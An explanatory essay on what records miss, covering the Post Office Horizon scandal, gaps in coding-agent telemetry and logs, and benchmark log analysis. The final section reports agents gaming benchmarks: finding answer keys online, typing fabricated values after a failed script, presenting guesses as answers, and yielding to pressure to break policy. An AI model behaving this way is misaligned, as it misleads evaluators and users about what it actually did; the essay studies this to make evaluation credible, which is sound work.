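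For 108 of the 112, a transaction correction or a reversal by the postmaster had already put the accounts right. Fraser found, on the evidence before him, that no postmaster ultimately had to pay for this bug, so Dalmellington is not an example of a wrongful conviction. It does show that Horizon could produce a large false debt, and that the fault could go unrecognised for five years while people corrected its effects one by one.

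In two of the remaining four cases, which involved duplicates of £25,000 and £2,500, the Post Office concluded that nothing had gone wrong, partly because neither branch had complained. Fraser noted that nobody appeared to have asked the postmasters.

The Post Office's barrister put it to the claimants' expert that an outsider could not tell whether someone had entered a delivery twice by mistake or because of what the screen showed. The Post Office made this point in its own defence, but Fraser thought it helped the claimants, because the bug left no visible sign and looked exactly like human error. A record of keystrokes would not have settled the question, because the postmistress did press Enter each time and the explanation was in what Horizon had just shown her.

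### The argument from general reliability

Horizon handled about six million transactions a day, and most caused no dispute. The Post Office's expert, Dr Worden, tried to base a defence on this, calculating that a hypothetical bug had about two chances in a million of affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month.

Fraser gave the calculation no weight as evidence. It assumed that bugs struck branches at random, but the Dalmellington fault affected only cash deliveries that staff entered by hand. In *Outreach rems*, a set of internal Fujitsu emails, Chambers estimated that about 950 of some 11,075 branches could make transfers between branches. The calculation also treated the claimants as a random sample of postmasters, but they had joined the case because they had unexplained shortfalls.

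Even if bugs are rare, a bug may still be the most likely cause of a shortfall that has already appeared, because theft by a particular postmaster in a particular month is rare too.

### Extracts and the full audit data

In the online version that replaced the original Horizon in 2010, entries from the counter went first to a central branch database, and a copy went to an audit store each night. The audit store was designed so that an entry could be written only once but read many times, and it included branch staff's keystrokes. Other copies went to the Post Office's management systems, including Credence. Credence did not hold the full record of keystrokes, though a senior Post Office witness told the court that it did.

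The Post Office relied mainly on management data in disputes with postmasters and when it cross-examined them at trial. It had to request audit data from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds per request above an annual allowance. The Post Office's barrister argued that nobody could sensibly open the audit store hundreds of times a day to decide routine corrections. Fraser accepted this, but saw no good reason to leave the audit data unread when a postmaster disputed the accounts, and even less reason when she faced prosecution.

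A small case from the Lepton branch shows what the extracts could get wrong. On 4 October 2012 a customer paid a phone bill of £76.09 by withdrawing £80 from a bank account and taking £3.91 in change. Credence showed that the postmaster had then reversed the bill payment. The Post Office sent him a correction for £76.09, which he paid, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. When the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins consulted the audit data, he found that the postmaster had not reversed the payment. (The Post Office's report on the incident times the reversal at 10:37 and the payment at 10:42, which is the wrong way round.)

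Fraser observed that the error would not have been discovered if the postmaster had paid. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, so the number of known errors of this kind is a poor guide to how many there were.

Credence also had weak controls. The auditors Ernst & Young reported in March 2011 that outside developers could make uncontrolled changes to its software and data. Several users could alter its reports without documented approval, including reports the Post Office might rely on as evidence.

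The audit data was better, but even an intact audit trail could contain a wrong figure. In the "suspense account" bug, Horizon failed to delete some temporary data and used it again a year later. It prompted the affected postmasters to clear amounts that belonged to the previous year, in one case a loss of £9,799.88. Jenkins wrote that the audit trail was not corrupt, because it accurately recorded the transaction in which the postmaster cleared the incorrect amount. Somebody had to recalculate the correct amount from the previous period's closing balances and the logged transactions.

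Fraser called audit data "a complete and accurate record of everything that has occurred", but his own findings included gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store among the failures of Horizon's controls. The audit data was a good check on Credence because it preserved the entries separately from the later processing, but it was a weaker check on the counter software, which supplied the entries to both Credence and the audit store.

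### Who wrote the entry

Fujitsu's support staff could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the postmaster's knowledge, though the Post Office's public statements had suggested otherwise for years. Mr Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, described how staff had inserted transactions in the system's early years. Fujitsu's witnesses at first contradicted him, then corrected their statements before they gave evidence (High Court, 2021). They disagreed partly about whether an inserted entry would carry a counter number above 32, which would distinguish it from the branch's own entries. Fujitsu's witnesses accepted that Roll was right, and Mr Godeseth, Horizon's chief architect and a witness for the Post Office, confirmed that an insertion could look as though the postmaster had made it.

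Both experts agreed that the most powerful kind of access, called APPSUP, let its holders do more or less whatever they wanted. Everyone in Fujitsu's specialist support team had it for many years, although internal documents said they should not. The claimants' expert counted 2,175 uses between 2009 and 2019, roughly one each working day. It is much harder to establish what people did with it, because there were no logs of privileged access before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs showed only when someone logged on and off. The experts did not consider even the later logs useful evidence of remote access.

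Most of the 2,175 uses may have been ordinary maintenance, and the number is tiny compared with six million transactions a day. The missing logs still matter because investigators would have needed them to rule out an insertion. No logs cover the years before 2009, so the lack of an entry from that period is not evidence that nothing was inserted.

The name on such an entry, like the shop manager's account name in the refund job, shows only which group of people could have made it. To narrow the group, an investigator needs a separate record of who had access at the time, and Fujitsu had not kept an adequate one.

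### The presumption that the computer was right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly when it produced evidence, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes this as a rebuttable presumption of the common law. Until 1999 the rule was nearly the reverse, because section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer was operating properly. Computer Weekly reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the change. *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), from the technology law society SCL, traces the current rule to the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999.

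The presumption exists for a practical reason. A fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents, most of them undisputed. *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, from National Technology News, reports the government's concern that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked.

The presumption is supposed to be easy to rebut. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI, 2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden moves to the party relying on it. But postmasters had little evidence to show this. They could see their own transaction logs for 42 days, later 60, and print them on till roll, but they could not see Fujitsu's incident reports, in which Chambers wrote in February 2006 that another bug had been "around for years". Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 entries from its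 log of known errors only in September 2019, after the trial had ended.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic systems in criminal justice, makes a similar criticism. It sees the postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption as a reason to move the burden of proving reliability to prosecutors and software developers. The case for doing so is strongest where the prosecutor controls the records that would reveal a fault, and much weaker for a text message that both sides accept as genuine.

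The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on reform between January and April 2025. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as a closed call for evidence, and the government that issued it had left office. According to EWI, the ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Horizon's data is hard to sort into these two categories. The system recorded keystrokes and generated shortfall figures, but the three extra deliveries at Dalmellington were generated by software and then stored as if they were recordings of events.

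### Convictions and the Inquiry

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* and found that the prosecutions had been an abuse of process. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 then quashed many more without individual appeals. By April 2025 the total was in the hundreds, according to Computer Weekly. Quashing convictions by statute was much quicker than hearing appeals, but it did not establish what caused the shortfall in each branch.

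The first volume of the Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. But the Post Office continued to present the system's data as accurate.

### What the record got right and wrong

Horizon's reliability varied over time. The experts agreed that the version in use from 2017 was relatively robust, and Fraser found far fewer bugs in it. The table separates the features for which the accounts were usable from the errors that other evidence exposed.

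| Feature | What held up | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Most counter transactions | A top-up that timed out appeared as successful | The failed transaction at the counter |
| Order and time | Dated entries that investigators could search | Credence and Fujitsu's data differed by an hour | A comparison of the two systems |
| Actor | Entries that branch staff made themselves | Credence attributed the Lepton reversal to the postmaster, and Fujitsu's insertions could look like branch entries | Audit data at Lepton, and Roll's testimony about insertions |
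| Information the actor had | Little in the accounts | The duplicate deliveries gave no sign that the screen had reappeared | Fujitsu's analysis of the scripts |
| Reason | Nothing in the accounts | The Post Office inferred carelessness or dishonesty from shortfalls | Postmasters' testimony and Fujitsu's incident reports |
| Effect | Balances whose underlying entries were correct | £24,000 that did not exist | The cash at the outreach branch and the £8,000 entry at the core branch |
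| Omissions | Keystrokes, in the audit data | Privileged access went unlogged before 2009, and later logs said little about it | The experts' review of the access logs |

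## What a coding agent's session records keep and leave out

Horizon's audit store and its management reports held versions of the same entries. The records of a coding agent, which edits source code and runs commands to test it, overlap much less because different programs write them for different purposes. Git, the version control system most programmers use, stores finished changes. A gateway, a program some companies place between their agents and the model servers, logs each request. The scaffold saves a transcript on the developer's machine.

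### One bug fix in three records

In this fictional session, a developer maintains the program that writes the shop's orders.csv, and the program leaves out refunds made after 11 p.m. At 9:14 on a Tuesday she asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent opens a new branch (a separate line of changes in Git) and starts to rewrite how the program stores all times in its database. It makes three commits there (stored sets of changes, each with a message, an author and a time), and six test runs fail. The developer asks why it is changing the database, then tells it to drop that and fix only the export. The agent deletes the branch and changes 12 lines in one file. Two more test runs fail and a third passes. She tells the agent to commit the change, which it does at 10:02.

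During those 48 minutes the scaffold sent 64 requests to the model server. The server rejected four because the company had exceeded its request limit, and answered the other 60. Of the 60 outputs, 55 contained a total of 71 tool calls. Four were replies to the developer's four messages. The remaining output was a summary of the earlier text, which the scaffold requested when the context window was nearly full.

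| What happened | Commit history | Gateway log | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 requests, four refused | Nothing | 64 entries with time, model, token counts and status | The 60 outputs |
| 71 tool calls | Nothing | No separate entries | Each call and its result |
| Eight failed test runs | Nothing | Nothing | What each run printed |
| A deleted branch with three commits | Nothing in the shared history | Token counts that do not distinguish this attempt from the next | The Git commands and the developer's instruction to drop the attempt |
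| The final commit | 12 changed lines, message, author, time | Nothing | The Git command and its result |
| A colleague's approval the next day | The merged change | Nothing | Nothing |

A colleague who reads only the commit history will see a neat 12-line fix, but not the roughly 35 minutes spent on the database or the developer's reason for stopping. Git keeps the deleted commits in the developer's own copy of the repository for some weeks, but the colleague never receives them.

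### Success rates that count only committed work

Researchers who study coding agents often work from commits, benchmark results and pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Messy Middle* that such datasets leave out failed retries, switches to a fallback model, routing decisions and abandoned sessions. Collecting more of the same data would not help, because a session that ends without a commit leaves nothing to collect.

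A dataset of commits overstates the success rate because it omits tasks that produced no commit. Suppose every task in a set calls for a code change. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that produce a commit, and $a$ the share of those commits that reviewers accept. The success rate over all tasks is $qa$, but the dataset gives $a$, which is too high by a factor of $1/q$. If 100 bug reports lead to 60 commits and reviewers accept 45, the dataset gives a success rate of 75 per cent, but the true rate is 45 per cent.

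The error can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 bugs. The first commits fixes for 90, of which reviewers accept 60, and the second commits fixes for 50, of which they accept 40. The second agent has the higher acceptance rate per commit, 80 per cent against 67, although it fixed 20 fewer bugs. The commit history doesn't contain $q$, so nobody can correct the figure from that source alone.

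A session without a commit may still have succeeded, since the developer may only have wanted an explanation of some code. Hou and colleagues also point out that an abandoned session looks the same, while it is running, as one whose commit has yet to appear. They propose either a time limit after which a session counts as abandoned or an explicit signal from the agent. Either method would misclassify some sessions.

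### Events for which no program writes an entry

Instrumentation is code that records what a program does as it runs. If a program has none, its work goes unrecorded, however carefully other records are stored.

Hou and colleagues found a large gap of this kind when they tested a tool that combines gateway traffic with the transcripts of four coding agents. Over 93 days, the transcripts contained 6,775 model requests from 51 sessions in 23 projects. The gateway captured 91 of them. The other 6,684 came from agents that had logged in through a subscription instead of an access key, and those requests never passed through the gateway. With coverage that low, a missing gateway entry is almost worthless as evidence. By the earlier formula for missing entries, it raises the odds that no request took place by about 1.4 per cent.

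The 98.7 per cent that the gateway missed reflects one small group's login habits, and a company that forces all its agents through the gateway would get a very different number. The researchers call the trial a design probe, not a validation study. But the gap is a structural distortion, so another 93 days of the same practice would not narrow it.

A single program's records can also have smaller gaps. The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, describes an optional trace entry that stores a tool's output. The program writes this entry only when a tool call succeeds. If a call raises an error, another part of the trace can still mark it as failed, but the output that might explain the failure is missing. A file read also leaves no output entry if the file is an image, or if the agent has already read it and it has not changed. Web searches have left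 one only since version 2.1.283, so anyone interpreting an older log needs to know which version produced it.

### Content that the defaults leave out

Even where instrumentation exists, it may store only the outline of an event. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for logs, traces and measurements so that tools from different companies can read each other's data. In its format, a trace consists of spans, which are entries with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (April 2026 version) specify what a span for a model or tool call should contain.

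| | Included by default, where available | Included only if someone switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Type of operation, provider, model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason the output ended | Standing instructions, messages in and out, tool descriptions |
| Tool call | Tool name, an identifier for the call, type of error | Arguments and result |

For the fictional session, a default record would contain the names and durations of 71 tool calls. A test run and a branch deletion both go through the same command tool, so their entries would differ only in duration. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may not name the company that runs the model, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them on to other companies' models.

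OpenTelemetry leaves content out because it is often sensitive and bulky. Prompts can contain personal data, and a company may want its engineers to see performance figures but not customers' messages. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, describe the same trade-off for regulators, who would learn more from detailed logs, but those logs would cost more and reduce privacy. Employees also have an interest in what is logged, since, as Hou and colleagues note, a manager could use counts of turns and retries to rank developers. They propose an explicit ban on this.

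These conventions are not yet settled. They had the status "Development" in April, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only directs readers to a separate repository. Content capture still seems to be off by default after the move. Greptime (2026), a database company, wrote in May that users must enable it explicitly, and by August the software company TrueFoundry was describing it as an opt-in policy decision.

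Claude Code follows the same approach. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains that the program exports nothing until someone turns telemetry on. It then sends durations, model names and tool names, along with token counts if the server returned them. Four further settings add the prompts, the tools' arguments, the tools' inputs and outputs, and the complete requests and responses. Even the last setting blanks out the model's extended thinking (its chain of thought), so someone who turns on every setting still has to infer the reason for a step from the rest of the text.

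The text is still on the developer's machine. In the fictional session, her transcript contains the failed tests and her order to drop the database work. A security officer monitoring exported telemetry from another office sees neither unless someone changed the defaults beforehand.

### Truncated outputs and summarised context

A record may omit part of a long tool result. Claude Code cuts each exported value at 60 kilobytes by default. For tool outputs, it marks the cut and gives the original length, so a reader knows that text is missing and how much.

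What the cut removes depends on where the important part was. Many test programs print thousands of lines of progress and list the failures at the end. If such a program prints 300 kilobytes and the exporter keeps the first 60, the failures are gone. Logged requests have a similar problem. Each request contains the whole conversation so far, so late in a long session every one of them exceeds the limit. If the cut keeps the beginning, the logged requests will all hold the same opening messages and none of the latest ones. (Anthropic offers a setting that writes complete requests to files instead.)

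An exporter shortens a result only in the record, whereas a scaffold can shorten it before the model receives it. The model may therefore have received all 300 kilobytes, even though the record shows only part of them.

Summarizing earlier context has the opposite effect on someone reading the transcript, who sees text that the model no longer had. In the fictional session, suppose an error message from the deleted branch showed that the monthly sales report has the same 11 p.m. bug. The scaffold then replaces the older text with a summary that covers the failed attempt and the developer's wishes but not the sales report. The agent fixes the export and leaves the report alone. A reviewer who reads the transcript from the top finds the error message and concludes that the agent ignored a warning, but the warning was no longer in the model's input when it produced the fix. To judge this fairly,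 the reviewer needs to know where the scaffold inserted the summary and what it contained.

### Sampling and expiry

A busy service can produce more traces than its owner wants to store, so many monitoring systems keep only a random sample. If a whole task is recorded as one trace and the system keeps each trace with probability $p$, the task's record is kept in full with probability $p$ and otherwise lost entirely.

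Tasks often consist of several traces, though. In Claude Code, each message from the user starts a new one. The traces share a session number, but a sampler that draws separately for each trace takes no account of that. For a task with $k$ traces,

$$P(\text{all kept}) = p^k, \qquad P(\text{at least one kept}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The developer sent four messages, so $k=4$. If the system samples each trace separately and keeps a tenth of them, the chance of keeping the complete session is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The chance of keeping at least one of the four traces is about 34 per cent. About 85 per cent of the four-message sessions in the store appear as a single trace, and an analyst who doesn't know this will take these sessions for short, simple jobs. Sampling once per session fixes this by restoring the chance of keeping the complete session to $p$, which is a tenth here.

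Random sampling at least leaves averages over individual traces roughly right. Some systems instead wait until a trace is finished, keep all those with errors and sample the others. If 10 per cent of traces contain an error and the system keeps a tenth of the rest, the stored error rate is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 53\%$$

If a system stores every error but only one in ten successes, an analyst who knows the rule can easily correct for it by counting each stored success ten times. A system that decides whether to keep a span when it starts cannot favour errors, because none has happened yet. OpenTelemetry asks tools to supply the model name and server address then because a sampler might need them.

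Stored records also expire. Chan and colleagues mention that Google's "no-logging" terms for business customers still let it keep logs for 72 hours, so an investigator who asks on the fourth day may be too late. They argue that some logs should long outlast the agent, because harm can appear late. A hiring agent's bias, for instance, may become visible only when someone compares years of decisions.

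Some entries never reach the store. Claude Code collects traces and log entries in memory and sends them every five seconds. If something kills the process, the unsent entries are lost.

### Combining the gateway log and the transcript

Each record lacks something that another contains, so the obvious step is to join them. Hou and colleagues propose a five-layer structure for this, which they call a runtime transaction schema.

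| Layer | Typical fields | Existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and session | Session, developer, agent program | Mainly the transcript |
| Task context | Task number, type of task, project | No standard source for the task number or type |
| Routing | Model requested, model that answered, fallbacks | Mainly the gateway |
| Execution | Time, token counts, status, retries, cost | Time and token counts in both |
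| Outcome | Link to a commit or pull request, type of result | Neither |

The schema organises entries by task, which may span several sessions, because a record of single requests can mislead about cost. The researchers imagine a team that switches to a provider charging 60 per cent less per request and finds two weeks later that its total spending has risen. For requests of equal size, spending rises once the agents need more than 2.5 times as many requests, since $1/0.4 = 2.5$. If the gateway log has no task numbers, the team cannot use it to tell which tasks needed the extra requests.

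Matching gateway entries to transcript entries is the hard part, because the two share no request number. The researchers' tool pairs them if the times are close and the model names and token counts agree. The researchers have not measured how often it makes a wrong match or misses a right one. Two agents using the same model at the same time could plausibly produce entries that fit each other's requests.

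Model names are also unreliable for matching transcripts to gateway logs. In a controlled run of 60 requests, the gateway log listed MiniMax-M2.7 for every request, while the transcript listed claude-sonnet-4-6. The gateway had redirected the requests, but the transcript kept the model name Claude Code requested. A rule that compares the transcript's name with the model that answered would reject all 60 correct matches. Comparing names can work only if the gateway also records the requested name, which the schema stores in a separate field.

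The mismatch affects research as well as accounting, because someone who studies the 60 transcripts to find out how Claude Sonnet behaves would be studying another company's model. The gateway log is the better source for identifying which model answered, though the transcript shows more about what the session was about.

A transcript entry with no matching gateway entry is also ambiguous. The agent may have used a subscription, so no gateway entry existed, or the matching rule may have failed. Hou and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved.

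### The full input before every model call

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built a framework called TRACE for experiments on agents. Before every model call, TRACE stores the complete context that the scaffold assembled, and then the request as sent to the provider. It also logs each tool description and tool call, changes to files, and the selection and insertion of memories, which are notes about the user that some agents carry over from earlier conversations. The record therefore shows what information the model had at each step, so a reader doesn't have to work out whether a summary had already replaced some passage.

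Hagar's experiment shows why this can matter. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. In nine of the ten conditions, the scaffold placed a short memory about the user just before the question, in a message that an ordinary user interface would not show. The memory was empty in the tenth. Each model answered each question ten times per condition, for a total of 3,000 trials.

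When the memory named a publisher that the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. A memory about distrust of mainstream media raised the share of answers that cited an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. The share rose from 24 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

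A record of the visible conversation would contain the same question and search results with or without the memory. A reader comparing two such records would have to attribute the different citations to chance or to the model. For an agent with memories, the record accurately shows what information the agent had only if it includes the text that users do not see.

The stored input still doesn't show what caused a particular answer. Opus 5.5 cited the doubtful articles in about a quarter of its answers even when its input contained no memory, so when a single log contains both the memory and the citation, the model might have cited the articles anyway. Hagar could attribute the average change to the memory because he varied it while keeping the question, the search results and their order the same.

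Storing everything also takes space, because each input repeats most of the one before. If every one of 60 calls adds 2,000 tokens to the context, a transcript that stores each addition once contains 120,000 tokens. The 60 complete inputs together contain

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 60) = 3{,}660{,}000$$

which is about 30 times as many. A scaffold could avoid most of this by storing each passage once and listing the passages that went into each request. TRACE runs on a small open-source scaffold under a researcher's control, and Hagar does not present it as a copy of commercial products. Still, nothing in the method is specific to elections, and a coding agent's scaffold assembles its input in much the same way.

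### Times and order when programs run in parallel

When a single agent makes one tool call at a time, the order of entries in its transcript is very reliable. Each request contains the results of earlier calls, so those results must have existed before the request was sent, even if the timestamps suggest otherwise.

Parallel work weakens this. Suppose that one output in the fictional session contained two tool calls, one to edit the settings file for the tests and one to run the tests. The scaffold started both at once:

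| Tool call | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the settings file | 9:31:02.0 | 9:31:02.4 |
| Run the tests | 9:31:02.1 | 9:31:40.0 |

Both entries are accurate, but these times don't show whether the tests used the old settings or the new ones. If the scaffold writes each entry when the call finishes, the edit will also come first in the file, and a reader will naturally assume that the tests ran on the edited version. A second source could settle the question, such as test output that lists the settings the program loaded.

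Comparing times from two machines adds another uncertainty. If each clock may be off by up to 50 milliseconds, two events logged less than 100 milliseconds apart could have happened in either order. The order in which entries reach a central store is also unreliable when each program sends its entries in batches.

The tree structure of a trace links a tool call to the user's message that led to it, but it does not put calls under the same message in order. A call's place in the tree also doesn't always show when it ran. In Claude Code, for example, an administrator's script can postpone a tool call. If the call runs when the user resumes the session later, its entries join the trace of the earlier message.

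In Claude Code, the span for a tool call includes any time the program spent waiting for the user's permission, so a four-minute call may have been a slow command or a quick one that waited for approval. Readers can tell which it was because Claude Code also logs the wait and the execution separately, but they couldn't tell from a log that recorded only the total.

### Logging code written by agents

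Coding agents also write some of the code that records what other programs do, which affects what later investigators will find. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source projects. They searched the changes for logging statements, the lines of code that write log entries.

The differences between agents and people were modest. In 45 of the 77 projects with any logging changes, agents touched logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. Across all projects, the shares were about 21 per cent for agents and 23 per cent for people. Where both added or changed logging, agents made about 30 per cent more of these edits per thousand changed lines, mostly because their pull requests were smaller. Among pull requests with more than 2,500 changed lines, the rates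 were almost equal.

The placement of logging statements may matter more than their number. Agents logged errors much as people did. But in about a third of the projects, people placed more logging inside loops than agents did, and in a quarter, people wrote more entries at the "info" level, which covers normal events such as a completed operation.

The study's claim that agents fail to follow 67 per cent of requests about logging rests on very few cases. Only 61 of the 1,308 pull requests with visible instructions had one about logging. The 67 per cent matches the 15 pull requests whose logging instruction came from the task description, where agents failed to comply in ten. In another 36, a general instruction file in the project asked for more logging, and agents complied in only three. The researchers concede that some agents may never have received those files. A general rule such as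 "log all exceptions" may also have been irrelevant to the change the agent was making.

They also found that people made 72.5 per cent of the later changes to logging in agents' pull requests, and they call these people "silent janitors" who clean up after the agents. That reading is debatable, because logging written by people needed revision slightly more often, in 82 per cent of their pull requests compared with 77 per cent of the agents'.

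The data comes from agents that used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so current agents may do better or worse. If agents keep placing logging statements in the same pattern, programs will have logs that cover errors well but include little about ordinary operation. When such a log has no entries for an hour, it will be harder to tell whether the program was working normally or had stopped.

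## Benchmark logs that correct the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of grading the results. Benchmarks for AI agents usually report the share of tasks an agent passed, which in Shorrock's terms is work-as-measured. The log of a run shows how the agent reached its answer, which a pass alone doesn't. Researchers who read the logs have found passes that agents hadn't earned and failures caused by faults in the test.

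### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Docent

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which covered web browsing, programming, scientific research and airline customer service. They used ten scaffolds, most of them built for a single benchmark. The agents made 21,730 attempts at tasks, at a total cost of about $40,000. (The total has since grown to 26,597, according to the project's website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.)

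The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, far too many for a research team to read. Even one transcript can have hundreds of thousands, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts* by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce built a tool called Docent, which uses language models to search transcripts for a behaviour that the user describes.

Kapoor and colleagues loaded 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks into Docent. They began with simple questions, such as whether the agent had double-checked its result, and refined each into a rubric, a written procedure for answering it. One rubric flagged any web agent that failed at the same action at least twice in a row without trying something different. GPT-5 then applied the rubrics to the transcripts.

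### An answer in the benchmark's own dataset

AssistantBench consists of questions that take several web searches to answer. One asked for the closest eatery to Harkness Memorial State Park in Connecticut that is still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed 20 steps to answer it. At step 16, the agent opened a page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The page contained the same question with the answer "McDonald's". The agent noted that the dataset appeared to be a benchmark for testing AI systems. It then set itself the goal of verifying the answer and searched for the opening hours of a McDonald's near the park.

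If the agent submitted "McDonald's", it would get the same score as an agent that had compared the local restaurants. The log shows that the first agent was confirming an answer it already had, which is much easier.

Kapoor and colleagues count eight cases in which an agent came across a benchmark answer online. Their summary describes agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task", which is harsher than the three runs they print warrant. Kirgis (2025), one of the researchers, said in a talk, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, that the dataset simply appeared in a web search in the McDonald's run. In another run, the same model searched for dog genome files and opened a Hugging Face page. It noted that the page contained the question but not the answer, and went on searching. In the third, GPT-4.1 found the right place in a summary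 of a scientific paper, then submitted a blank answer. None of these three logs shows an agent copying an answer into its submission, though the other five may.

### Values typed in after a script failed

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published research by running its code. In one run, DeepSeek V3 had to process an R Markdown file, a document that mixes text with code in the statistical language R. Kirgis reports that this step failed and that the agent answered with a value typed in rather than computed. Kapoor and colleagues write that the agent edited the file by hand and added values "taken from thin air". A grader that checks only the final number would pass such a value if it fell within the accepted range.

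On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to write a function that calculates Chern numbers, whole numbers that physicists use to classify certain materials. Its function created a grid of zeros and returned it unchanged, as anyone can see from the submitted code. The reader needs the log to detect the problem in the DeepSeek case, because a typed-in number looks the same as a computed one and only the earlier steps show the failure and the edit.

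Some agents were open about what they were doing. An agent running o4-mini could not run the simulations for one CORE-Bench paper, so it wrote that it would return the most plausible answers and described them as best guesses in a code comment. It then gave the answers, the names of two scheduling programs, without saying they were guesses.

### Faults in the scaffold and the grading

TAU-bench Airline tests agents on requests from a simulated airline customer. The benchmark's official repository includes a scaffold that puts worked examples into the model's input. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold when they found, using Docent, that the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. They discarded all the accuracy results from that scaffold. They say, correctly, that accuracy scores alone would never have exposed the leak, but someone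 could have found it by checking the example file before paying for any runs.

Other faults made agents look worse than they were. AssistantBench's instructions tell agents to return blank text if they can't find an answer, but the scaffold's instructions told them to return an answer and set a "success" field to false. When one question asked for the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island during a certain period, Claude Opus 4 set the field to false and explained at length why it could not tell, and the grader treated the explanation as an attempted answer. The benchmark also counts a wrong answer if an agent exceeds a provider's request limit and stops without reporting the error.

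Logs can also show why two models score differently. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on the Terminal-Bench benchmark, with the same scaffold. Transluce used Docent to find out why, according to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The newer model ran out of time in 49 per cent of runs, compared with 29 per cent for the older one. Transluce attributes the lower score to time-outs and not to performance, though speed still matters to users who need results quickly.

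### The argument that evaluation needs logs

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that people draw three conclusions from a benchmark score that the score alone cannot support. The first is that the agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to test, but on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, some agents found the future version of the code in the Git history. The second is that the ability will be useful outside the test, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing SWE-bench solutions. The third is that a high-scoring agent is safe to use, but an agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a Git branch both score zero.

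The researchers' main example is TAU-bench Airline, this time with a different scaffold and 13 models. They used a strict measure called pass^5, the chance that five attempts at the same task all succeed:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}5 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{5}}{\binom{n_i}{5}}$$

$T$ is the number of tasks, $n_i$ the number of attempts at task $i$, and $c_i$ the number that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts at a task scores zero for it.

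The researchers looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed, and in particular at those where the more capable agents did relatively worse. A task that is merely hard should favour capable agents, so the reverse suggests a fault. After automated labelling and a manual check, they judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow.
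- Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions.
- Eight had database or grading errors. In one of them, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Since the two halves of the benchmark are the same size, the average on the faulty half must have been about 1.6 per cent. The increase alone is weak evidence that the removed tasks were faulty, because removing the tasks that agents usually fail raises the average on any benchmark. The better evidence is the individual faults, which Kirgis and colleagues list task by task so that others can check them.

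The logs also showed how often each agent gave in to customer pressure, which the scores did not. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

### Objections

Kirgis and colleagues accept that better benchmark design could in theory be enough, but they argue that no designer can foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks. CORE-Bench, released in 2024, supports their argument. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that log analysis uncovered 15 task-level errors and 20 tasks with exploitable shortcuts in the benchmark. Its grading was also too strict in places. According to Princeton University, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 per cent under automatic grading but 95.5 per cent after manual scoring, and the university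 then declared the benchmark solved.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This is their answer to those who might say that only the outcome matters, and that finding a shortcut shows real ability. A real traveller would not care where the agent found the restaurant, but the shortcut in the McDonald's run would not help her, because nobody will have put her question online with the answer.

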